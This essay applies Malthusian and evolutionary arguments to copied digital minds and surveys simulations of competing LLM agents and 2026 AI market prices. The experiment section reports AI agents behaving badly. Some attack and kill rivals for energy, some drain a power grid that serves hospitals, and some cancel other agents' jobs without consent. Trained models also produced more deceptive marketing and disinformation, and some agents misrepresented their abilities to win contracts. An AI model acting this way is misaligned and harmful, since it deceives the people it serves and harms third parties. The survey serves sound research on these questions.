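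In the late nineteenth century, higher incomes began to go with smaller families instead of larger ones. Bouscasse and colleagues mention two possible reasons: education became more valuable, so parents had fewer children and taught them more, and women gained more say within marriage. *From Stagnation to Growth* (Galor, 2004) reviews economists' attempts to explain both the long stagnation and the escape from it with a single theory. According to Korinek, the escape led to labour replacing land as the scarce input, and output in advanced countries grew about 20-fold.

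So an equilibrium that had lasted for thousands of years ended without a world government or anyone planning it. Assadi warns that the escape may not be permanent either. If there is a limit to the wealth people can extract from fixed resources, growth in income per person must eventually stop, and the modern era might be a short period between two Malthusian ages.

As the valley example suggested, digital minds would find it much harder to keep their wages up through innovation. If each doubling of their wage let their population double one more time per year, and land mattered as much as it did in England before industry, the formula above implies that productivity would have to double roughly every year to keep wages at four times their no-growth level. The English needed productivity growth of only 6% per decade. If a disaster destroyed half the digital minds, wages would be halfway back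 to normal in about a year instead of a century or more. Economic historians who find weak Malthusian feedback are measuring how slowly humans breed, so their results give little reason to expect weak feedback among minds that copy themselves.

A new source of energy might help more. Coal let England use more energy than its land could supply, and fusion or solar collectors in space might do something similar for digital minds. Extra minds would hardly lower wages while such a source was still plentiful. But a population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, so it could quickly use all the energy from even a vast new source.

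Falling fertility is the hardest way out of Malthusian competition to imagine for minds that are copied. Human parents who want educated children must pay for years of schooling, which gives them a reason to have fewer. A lawyer's copies already have her training, so she doesn't have to choose between many copies and skilled ones. Selection might also favour the minds that most want to be copied. In *Future Fertility*, Hanson notes that evolution would not have favoured the small families common in rich countries, which suggests that low fertility might not last even among humans.

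### Whether selection will bring large families back

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) is the best-known forecast of this kind. It starts from twin and family studies showing that genes explain roughly 20% to 40% of the differences in family size within modern populations. In earlier populations the figure was close to zero, because selection had already removed most of the relevant differences. Contraception and new ways of living then gave people new choices, and they responded differently, partly for genetic reasons.

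Children from large families make up more of the next generation than their parents did of the last. In one Danish group born in 1968–69, the 8.8% who had at least four siblings produced 15.1% of the group's births up to 1994. Collins and Page use a formula from animal breeding:

rise in average fertility per generation = heritability × (average family size counted by child − average family size counted by parent)

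If one woman has no children and another has four, the average is two children per woman, but every child grows up in a family with four children. Under the spread of family sizes that the forecast assumes, the average child's family always has exactly one more child than the average woman has. At a heritability of 0.3, this raises fertility by 0.3 children per generation. The forecast for 2100 is therefore 2.21 children per woman and a world population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the United Nations' method.

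The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* says the forecast rests on strong assumptions but shows the idea to be highly plausible. Collins and Page admit that culture could upset the forecast. Fertility could stay low if people keep inventing ways of living that compete with having children, such as virtual reality.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, make a stronger objection. Consider a group whose women have more children than average. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

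daughters per woman × share of daughters who keep the group's habits > 1

If women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters keep the group's habits, each woman has an average of 0.96 daughters who keep them, and the group shrinks. In a fuller version of this example, a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women join the high-fertility group, yet the whole population still declines by about 1% per generation. The number of daughters per woman isn't fixed either. Fertility was falling in 46 of the 48 countries studied and in all 16 groups of Indian women. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but those born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer than those born in the 1940s.

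So far the evidence favors the objectors. In *Fertility is going to go up* (2013), Jason Collins predicted that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase. Arenberg and colleagues point out that the later model by Collins and Page implies constantly rising fertility once a country has completed its demographic transition, but developed countries had not experienced this over the previous half-century. A few decades of data can't settle what will happen over many generations, but the human evidence doesn't show that selection must reverse low fertility.

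The objection is much weaker for copying. A copy starts with all the original's preferences, so the share that keeps the wish to multiply could be close to 100%. A mind can also make far more than 1.2 copies. If each mind made ten, the lineage would grow as long as more than one copy in ten wanted to do the same. Minds could change their preferences after copying, and a fashion for not copying might spread among them. But the fashion would have to reach nearly every lineage to stop the growth, and lenders would have good reason to look for the exceptions.

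### A change that nobody chose

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example of competition producing an outcome that few people would have wanted. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than foragers did, so they could support larger populations. When growing populations fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed.

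Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers (Larsen 1995 and Lambert 2009, cited by Assadi). Much of the evidence for such comparisons comes from skeletons, because childhood hunger and long illnesses leave marks on teeth and bones. This evidence is incomplete, since a disease that kills quickly may leave no mark. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people had no way to agree across continents to remain foragers, and a single band that refused to farm would eventually have faced more numerous neighbours.

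Ashraf and Galor's results fit this story well. Regions that took up farming early had more people in 1500, but they were not clearly richer. The example also applies to digital minds better than the wage evidence does, because it doesn't depend on how fast humans breed. It requires only that one way of life supports more people on the same resources and that having more people helps win conflicts. A community of digital minds that used half its computing power for leisure might be in the foragers' position next to one that used none.

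A smaller population of digital minds might or might not lose to its neighbours, depending on whether they could take its hardware. Foragers had few ways to defend their land against a larger population. Assadi also notes that competition doesn't decide everything. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make their economies more competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries, though they were not obviously the most competitive option. He suspects that modern wealth and fast technological change make such choices easier now than they were in the past or may be in the future.

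### What competition produced in nature

Farming suggests that competition can make lives worse, but Millidge argued in his San Diego talk that it also produced most of what people value. He began with plankton, which compete intensely in much the same water and live on the same sunlight. The ocean contains a huge variety of them, whereas it should contain only one kind by now if competition always ended with one perfect competitor.

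Part of the explanation is that no organism can be best at everything. Energy used to grow fast can't be used for defence, and further improvements in one ability tend to bring smaller benefits. New species also create openings for others that eat them or live on their waste. Millidge put most weight on *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's growth rate depends on how common it is. A very common species is a large target, so predators, parasites and rivals evolve to exploit it, and rarer species with different weaknesses become more common.

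Suppose a new design of digital mind grows by 12% per year when it is rare. As it spreads, attackers study its flaws and rivals learn to undercut it, so its growth rate falls by one percentage point for each tenth of the population it makes up. All other minds grow by 6% per year. The new design's share stops rising at 60% of the population, and the others survive. The leisured lineage in the earlier example dwindled because it grew at 9% and its rival at 10%, however rare it became. If being rare had given it even a small advantage, it might have kept a stable share.

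Frequency dependence is a good reason to doubt that all digital minds would become identical. It gives much less reason to expect them to be happy or kind, since a thousand species of parasite would also be diverse. It would preserve a taste for music only if that taste came with a working method that succeeded more when few others used it.

Millidge argues that competition rewards affection and friendship because cooperative groups tend to win. Play and curiosity help an animal to explore, and anger and envy lead it to punish those who take more than their share. Many other mammals seem to have versions of these drives. Human cultures turned them into ideas they could teach to children, such as duty, honour and justice. Where life is easy, Millidge expects values to drift at random, mostly in directions that nobody would admire.

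Alexander, by contrast, thought that surplus wealth helped protect human values from competition. He and Millidge could both be right, because they have different values in mind. Alexander's rats lost their art, which didn't help them get food, while Millidge's examples are all traits that helped their owners survive. Millidge's argument gives some reason to expect cooperation in a crowded world of digital minds, but not art that doesn't help its makers survive. Even cooperation isn't guaranteed, since the same competition also produced parasites such as tapeworms.

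Millidge accepts that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. Individuals must be able to gain by working together and to communicate well enough to arrange it. He also lists these:

- They have roughly similar power, so that a coalition can restrain anyone who cheats.
- They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes a good relationship worth keeping.
- They remember past behaviour, so that cheats get a bad reputation.
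- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

A standard calculation illustrates the value of repeated dealings. Suppose two partners each score 3 per round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat scores 5 and the victim gets nothing. If the victim never trusts a cheat again, honesty is the better strategy as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. A copy that exists for only one afternoon may have almost no chance of meeting the same partner again, so it has little reason of its own to be honest. Its lineage might still care about its reputation, if others can tell which lineage a copy belongs to.

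Large gaps in power would weaken cooperation more seriously. Millidge distinguishes a mind stronger than any other, which a coalition can still restrain, from one stronger than all the others combined, which it cannot. Copying might help one mind reach that second position. A pharaoh who sent out an army had to trust a general who might want the throne, and such problems limited the size of empires. A digital ruler could send a copy of itself instead. Even if power among digital minds stayed balanced, humans might be too weak to matter in their coalitions, much as farm animals are in ours.

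If rival minds could merge, they might combine their goals and become one agent instead of bargaining. Millidge compares this to single cells joining into animals, and suggests that a merged mind would need defences against a kind of cancer, in which one part multiplies for its own benefit. Such a mind might offer generous terms to attract new members, but it would have less need to do so once it had absorbed most of its rivals.

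Mutual inspection could make cooperation easier while removing some of the reasons for human values. If digital minds could read each other's code and thoughts, they might be unable to deceive one another. They would then trade and keep agreements more reliably than people do, but would have little use for anger at cheats or for loyalty that others can't verify. A mind with enough computing power could also calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it instead of following a rule against betrayal. If it found that betrayal was never beneficial, its partners would be as safe as if it were honest, until circumstances changed and betrayal became beneficial.

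## Experiments in which AI agents compete for work and survival

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, resemble copied digital workers more closely than plankton or Stone Age farmers do, and researchers have begun to put them into small simulated economies. Each agent is a language model with a *prompt*, a written description of its situation and sometimes of its goal. Every round, it reads what has happened and picks an action, such as bidding for a job or robbing a neighbour. Researchers can copy an agent exactly, give it a bank balance and switch it off when the money runs out.

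### Bidding for jobs

For *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2026), Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar built a simulated gig platform called AI-Work. Eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, competed with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. The platform listed 16 jobs a round, and no agent could take more than three. In each round an agent either bid for jobs or skipped the bidding to train a skill. Apart from some random noise, the platform ranked bids by

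score = reputation^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ price)^0.4

An agent with a reputation of 0.6 therefore had to bid about 65% of the budget to match an agent with a reputation of 0.8 that bid the full budget.

The models settled on different strategies. GPT-OSS-120B won jobs at an average of 55% of the budget and took the largest share of the market, 15.0%. Gemini spent 13% of its rounds on training and took 10.9%. Llama never trained and took 3.7%, less than either fixed strategy.

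When the platform published winning prices, agents undercut each other round after round. Prices stayed lower than under secret bidding, and agents trained less. They trained more when clients paid for the quality of work instead of a flat fee. The price cuts fit Hanson's forecast. The drop in training fits less well, because he expected selection to favour long-run returns, but AI-Work has no selection. An agent's income was the sum of its winning bids, with no running costs, so no agent could go broke and the experiment can't show where prices would stop falling.

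Chiu and colleagues also measured inequality. When agents can do many jobs at once, those with the best reputations get most of the work. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 with 64 kinds of job, because agents could then occupy separate niches. Both figures come from simulations of 100 agents acting at random, so they reflect the platform's rules, not the behaviour of language models.

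### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 customers played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular pitch. A second training method also used the customers' explanations of their choices.

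According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Some of these pairs combine results from different models. The 6.3% comes from a version of Llama that won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained model, and deceptive pitches from that version rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from another version of Llama that also learned from explanations. The election pair combines Llama's vote figure with Qwen's disinformation figure. Only the social media figures all come from one trained model.

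The starting rates were also low. Llama's 14.0% increase was from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. Qwen's social media disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. The trained Llama's sales skill also carried over to human participants, who preferred its pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment's main weakness is that the simulated customers saw only the pitches. They couldn't discover a lie, warn anyone or refuse to buy again, so it leaves out the repeated dealings and memory of past behaviour that Millidge thinks cooperation needs.

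### Competing to survive

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself expensive. Their five agents were small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each agent started with a store of energy and paid for every token, or fragment of a word, that it generated:

energy cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(parameters in billions)

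Agents used 30 units of energy per thousand tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 with a 9-billion-parameter one. They gained 200, 500 or 800 units for correctly answering an easy, medium or hard exam question, and they shut down if their energy reached zero.

When the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in all five runs. The 8-billion-parameter model lasted 14 rounds on average and the 9-billion-parameter model about 5. The larger models lost more energy per token and also wrote about twice as many tokens. No agent shut down after the researchers removed the part of the energy loss that depended on model size, but this also halved the energy lost per token for the smallest models and cut it by two-thirds for the largest, which made survival easier for all of them.

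When the researchers changed the goal to the group's total energy, small models gave energy away to revive large ones, and some of the donors shut down as a result. Every agent then used more energy than it earned. Agents rarely harmed each other directly. When the researchers added a way to ruin a job for everyone else that took little energy, only one model used it, four times in total.

Each round opened with a discussion, which also used energy for every token. Without the discussion, agents more often chose the same job and had to split the reward, but they generally survived longer. By Robin Hanson's test, conversation in this economy was a frill. But selection could not remove it, because the agents couldn't skip it and couldn't reproduce.

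In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami let agents roam a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill each other for it. The design follows Sugarscape, a simulation from 1996. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per model, so 83.3% would mean five trials out of six.

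Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are also larger models and don't fit that pattern. The result also depended on the prompt's wording. The standard prompt told agents that they could "attack and kill" others for energy. Adding one sentence that called the agent a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%.

Their test of reproduction is closer to what Malthus described. To reproduce, an agent had to spend 150 units of energy, the amount in three pieces of food. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, mostly as soon as they had enough energy, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. Running so many agents was expensive, so the researchers had to use only this one cheap model. They capped the population at 60 in later runs, so they never saw population growth alone exhaust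 the food.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025), by Zhou, Tang and colleagues, describes a simulation of hunter-gatherers in which cooperative agents did better than selfish ones. Each run started with eight GPT-5-mini agents, two of each moral type. Selfish agents cared only about themselves and kin-focused agents about their families. Reciprocal agents helped those who helped others, and universal agents helped everybody. Parents gave up health points to have children, who inherited their type. After 80 steps, universal agents were still alive in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4.

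Which type of agent did best depended on the conditions. Kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful, surviving in six of eight runs. Reciprocal agents did best when food was scarce or there was little time to talk, and universal agents survived in all four runs where agents couldn't see each other's types. With so few runs and only two founders of each type, luck could explain some of these differences.

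The rules also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Children were born with very little health and usually needed food from a parent, and the researchers defined selfish agents as parents who give no care. A selfish digital mind would not have this disadvantage, because its copies would not need care. A digital copy of a lawyer, for example, could start work the same afternoon.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how much food agents needed each turn to survive. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could gather, trade or fight. They completed 11 or 12 trades when they needed 2 units of food per turn, 29 when they needed 5, and 8 when they needed 7. Pasichnyk compares this to an old finding in psychology that moderate stress improves performance. However, the game with the highest food requirement lasted only 20 turns instead of 60, and its agents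 traded about twice as often per turn as those with the lowest. Much of the apparent fall in cooperation therefore came from early deaths.

He then made survival easy and let agents compete for mates. There were no attacks, down from 76 in a comparable survival game, and agents sent each other messages. But this was a single run on a smaller grid, with fewer turns and a different version of the software, and only three offspring were born. Even if the result replicates, it may not apply to digital minds, who don't need mates to reproduce.

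Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave four copies of the same model a shared battery and told them to survive for 13 turns. In the hardest version, all four could live if each took 2.5 units from the battery. An agent could also take 10 units from a power grid, but the prompt said that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and warned that taking its power would harm people. Across 570 runs with 11 models, some models almost never used the grid, while others used it up to 36 times in a run even when they had plenty of power. Scarcity made nearly half the models behave worse. Agents could give each other power but almost never did, and only half of the agents that behaved ethically survived. Being copies of one model wasn't enough to make them the self-sacrificing groups that Shulman imagined, though 13 turns gave them little time to learn to cooperate.

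### Sharing a budget

Agents can waste resources even when none of them is hostile. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one person, with a single coordinator serving everyone. They tested five recent models in 77 scenarios. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Coordinators running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of agents that could communicate achieved 30%, and teams that couldn't achieved 7%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

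Larger teams often did less. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank another agent's jobs without consent, while the GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities.

In another set of scenarios, personal assistants placed a joint order or booking, such as a shared meal with a spending cap. The coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the team did. The request had nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often committed before reading it. When a rule blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate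 of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time, but without those instructions.

These fixes suggest that the teams mostly suffered from inattention and unclear responsibility. No agent could earn money, go bankrupt or be replaced by a better one, so the study is little evidence of how such teams would fare under competition. Firms whose agents read their messages would presumably displace the others.

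Identical copies tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when they share resources. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. Gemini groups improved from 5.50 to 7.25. Haiku agents crowded onto the same option either way. A lineage of copied lawyers might therefore benefit from small differences between its members, even ones unrelated to talent.

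### Breeding agents by their earnings

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, comes closest to testing selection. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but each token cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers gave no information about the payments to the agents or to the model that reworded the prompts.

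Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines, but fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, where average use fell from 309 tokens to 160. Later prompts in that market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

These results are much more convincing because there was a control group, in which the researchers replaced two agents at random each round so that selection played no part. Accuracy in this group drifted up from 38% to 67%, perhaps by chance or because the rewording tended to make prompts more elaborate. Around half of the improvement in the market with fines might therefore have happened without selection. The collapse in the token market went against this drift, so selection is the best explanation for it.

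In the token market, working through a problem used resources and brought in nothing, like art among Alexander's rats. It nearly disappeared, although no agent decided to give it up. In the market with fines, the same habit was profitable and spread. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market with both token charges and fines, but their averages suggest that the careful agents from the market with fines would outcompete those from the token market. At the same rates, a typical agent from the market with fines would lose about 370 units a round, compared with about 510 for one from the token market.

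The experiment tests selection but not Malthusian competition, because an answer always paid 100 units, however many agents competed, and the population always stayed at 20. At the end of the token runs, the average agent was still spending 160 units to earn 100. Such an economy can maintain its population only because each new agent starts with 1,000 free units.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) found that selection by earnings can also improve useful work. Their agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to whichever agent took the previous step, so an agent can profit by leaving the task in a state that others want to continue from. Agents also pay rent. The system removes those that go bankrupt and creates new agents from rich ones, with slightly different prompts.

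On a set of mathematics problems, a population running on Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without the population's limits on answer length. But the average across runs was 43.9%, and it fell to between 39.0% and 41.8% when the researchers raised the rent or changed the rewards. As in the market with fines, the agents got better at what earned money, which here was solving the problem.

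Pilgrim and colleagues describe two related experiments. In one, by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a game of giving for ten generations, and the top half of each generation survived to advise newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5. In the other, by Ying and colleagues, agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. They learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

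### Why the results conflict

Competition made AI agents murderous in some experiments, generous in others, and only terser in others. The results differ partly because "scarcity" covers different situations. In the two-agent Sugarscape test, an agent could prolong its life only by taking the other's energy. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, small models could still earn a living by answering questions, and sabotage would have used up a turn. In Pasichnyk's games, total attacks fell from 76 or 85 to 19 as upkeep rose, because agents died before they could fight.

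Reputation matters as well. Customers in El and Zou's experiment could not punish liars, but in AI-Work an agent with a bad reputation lost future jobs. The hunter-gatherers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could watch each other for 80 steps, and it soon became clear which ones were selfish. Group size is a further complication, because an agent with only one rival has no third party to fear or appeal to, while one in a team of sixteen may assume that somebody else will act.

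Prompts can change how agents behave even when the incentives stay the same. One sentence about a game in the prompt stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks. Agents in the Energy Society donated nothing when told to maximise their own energy, but when told to maximise the group's, they made donations in up to 29% of their actions. Mohammadi and Yavari scored each agent's "guilt" and "satisfaction" and described the scores to the agent in words, which cut harmful choices by up to 54%.

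Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of advice about fairness as well as stories about desperate people. Masumori and Ikegami think their agents' concern for survival came from this writing. An agent that shares its last food may be drawing on it too. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave agents a shared stock of resources without telling them how their actions would affect their income, to make it harder for models to repeat a textbook solution. The agents could learn from more successful peers, punish each other and vote on rules. Some models still sustained cooperation much better than others, so companies' choices in training probably matter too.

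Whether the average agent is kind may not matter much to the bleak forecast, which requires agents to differ. They clearly do. Attack rates ranged from zero to 83% under the same prompt in the same hopeless situation. Selection would therefore have plenty of variation to act on, whether it favored attacking or sharing. Most of the survival experiments thus describe a possible starting population but provide little evidence about which of its members would have descendants.

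### What the designs leave out

A test of the forecast needs differences that copies inherit, copying that agents pay for out of their earnings, and enough generations for the mix to change. The experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Inherited differences | Earnings pay for copies | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | No | No copying | None |
| El and Zou | Popular messages shape the trained model | No | One round of training |
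| Hansen and colleagues | No | No copying | None |
| Masumori and Ikegami | None built in | Yes | Several, with a cap of 60 agents in the social runs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Moral type, without mutation | Yes, in health points | A few |
| Pasichnyk, mate-choice run | Abilities such as strength, with mutation | Yes, in food and tokens | Three births |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | No | No copying | None |
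| Paliskara and colleagues | No | No copying | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | Agents learn from successful peers | No | None, though rules change each round |
| Qi and colleagues | Prompts, with mutation | Wealth selects parents, but newcomers get starting money | Many |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts, with mutation | Profit selects parents, but newcomers get starting money | About two and a half |

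The last figure comes from the token market, where about two of the 20 agents went bankrupt each round. Over 25 rounds, about 50 agents were replaced, enough to renew the population two and a half times. The market with fines had too few replacements to renew the population once.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to having all three features, but its agents earn no wages, and hunting success and childcare determine which agents multiply. None of the experiments lets copying continue until extra workers drive pay down to the cost of running them.

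### An experiment that would test the forecast

Such an experiment could start from the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, with these changes:

1. Clients have a fixed total budget each round, so pay per answer falls as more agents compete.
2. Agents pay for their tokens, and clients reward correct answers.
3. Parents pay for their copies' starting balances, and nobody caps the population.
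4. Some prompts include a taste that costs tokens and earns nothing, such as writing a short poem after each job. Copies inherit the taste with small random changes.

If the forecast is right, the population will grow until a typical agent earns barely more than its token bill, and poems will then become rare. The claim about wages would be weaker if agents still earned well above their costs long after growth had stopped, as would the claim about selection if poets kept a steady share of the population. A control group with random replacement would show whether the rewording itself adds or removes poetry.

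The experiment would need far more agents and rounds than anyone has used so far. As a rule of thumb from population genetics, selection reliably outweighs chance only if a type's advantage per generation is larger than one divided by the population size. That threshold is 5% with 20 agents and 0.01% with 10,000. The experiment would need many rounds because even if poets leave 5% fewer copies per generation than everyone else, they take about 90 generations to fall from half the population to 1%.

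Researchers could then vary the conditions that theorists disagree about. In one version, they could instruct poets to save now and write later, which would test Christiano's argument that patient minds can keep their values. In another, they could let agents steal each other's balances, to see whether poets need secure property. In a third, they could publish each lineage's record, so that even a copy that exists for one afternoon would have its lineage's reputation to protect. Letting lineages limit their own copying would test whether a few defectors are enough to bring wages down.

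An experiment with 10,000 agents would be affordable. If each agent wrote 300 tokens a round, they would generate 3 billion tokens in 1,000 rounds. If a tenth of them were replaced each round, as in the token market, those rounds would span about 100 generations. For comparison, Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running their 74 benchmark scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes 3.4 billion tokens.

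## What today's AI markets show

Companies already rent out many copies of the same AI model and undercut each other on price, so we can compare part of the forecast with real prices and profits. Today's AI systems have no money of their own, so these markets can't show what AI systems would do with it.

### Prices and running costs

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other milestones, in data through early 2025, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

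*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured the price per token instead and found a 600-fold fall between 2020 and 2026. The cheapest class of models halved in price every 1.1 years and the middle class every 1.55 years, both faster than the two years Hanson assumed for computers. Epoch AI's figures are much larger partly because a token from a cheap model in 2026 does more than a token did in 2020. The most expensive models showed no clear price trend. Many of them reason at length before they answer, and Du found that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

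A small gap between a model's price and its running cost is better evidence of Malthusian competition than a falling price, because free entry should bring the price close to running cost. Prices could fall even under a monopoly, since better chips and software make a model cheaper to run and the monopolist might pass on part of the saving.

The gap between price and running cost widened in early 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion, or about $2.07 for each dollar. If the $5.6 billion includes training new models as well as running existing ones, the gap was wider than these figures suggest.

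Price competition has had a small effect on Anthropic so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by 47%, to $17 billion.

### Competition from open-weight models

The pressure is stronger from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo completed Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo averaged $1.41 a task, which implies about $14 a task for Opus 5.5. Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks, compared with 85.3% for Opus 5.5.

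Buyers care more about the cost of a success. If a buyer retries after each failure, with the same chance of success each time, a success costs about $2.16 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. But somebody also has to check each attempt, and if each check costs more than about $40, Opus becomes cheaper. Sellers can therefore charge ten times as much for a better digital worker as for a worse one while expensive humans check the work. Cheap and reliable automatic checking would remove much of that advantage.

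Similar open-weight models already cost about the same to use. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $1.58 a task, 12% more than Ergo (Amazon, 2026). Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on this test, including GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%). In this kind of work, closed-model developers could charge extra for a given level of skill for only about one generation.

Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points out that Amazon can give Ergo away and still make money by running it for customers. This comes close to free entry, since a firm that downloads Ergo pays no licence fee and needs only hardware. However, a company with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Amazon before it can sell Ergo as a service. Amazon itself charges $3 per million output tokens. The nearest thing on the market to a digital worker's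 hourly wage is the price of a copy writing nonstop at Ergo's standard speed of 400 tokens a second, which is about $4.30 an hour plus a charge for what it reads.

Some customers are switching to the cheaper models. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their AI bills were moving to open-source models. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Amazon gains from such a shift, but the bills are a plausible reason for it.

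The expensive models keep their advantage on the hardest work. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo passed 20.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 72.6%. If only one model can do a job, the customer has to pay what its developer charges, however many copies of weaker models are available.

Lower prices also increase demand. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that when tokens get cheaper, firms redesign their agents to reason for longer, remember more and use more tools, so total spending on computing rises. If this is right, the number of running copies could grow enormously before extra copies push the price down to the cost of running them.

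### Who receives the money

The chipmaker Nvidia is far more profitable than Anthropic. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the three months to the end of September, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue.

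In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations. Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic earned 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 19 in the previous quarter. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. These accounts cover one fast-growing company, but they fit the argument that owners of a scarce input collect much of the surplus.

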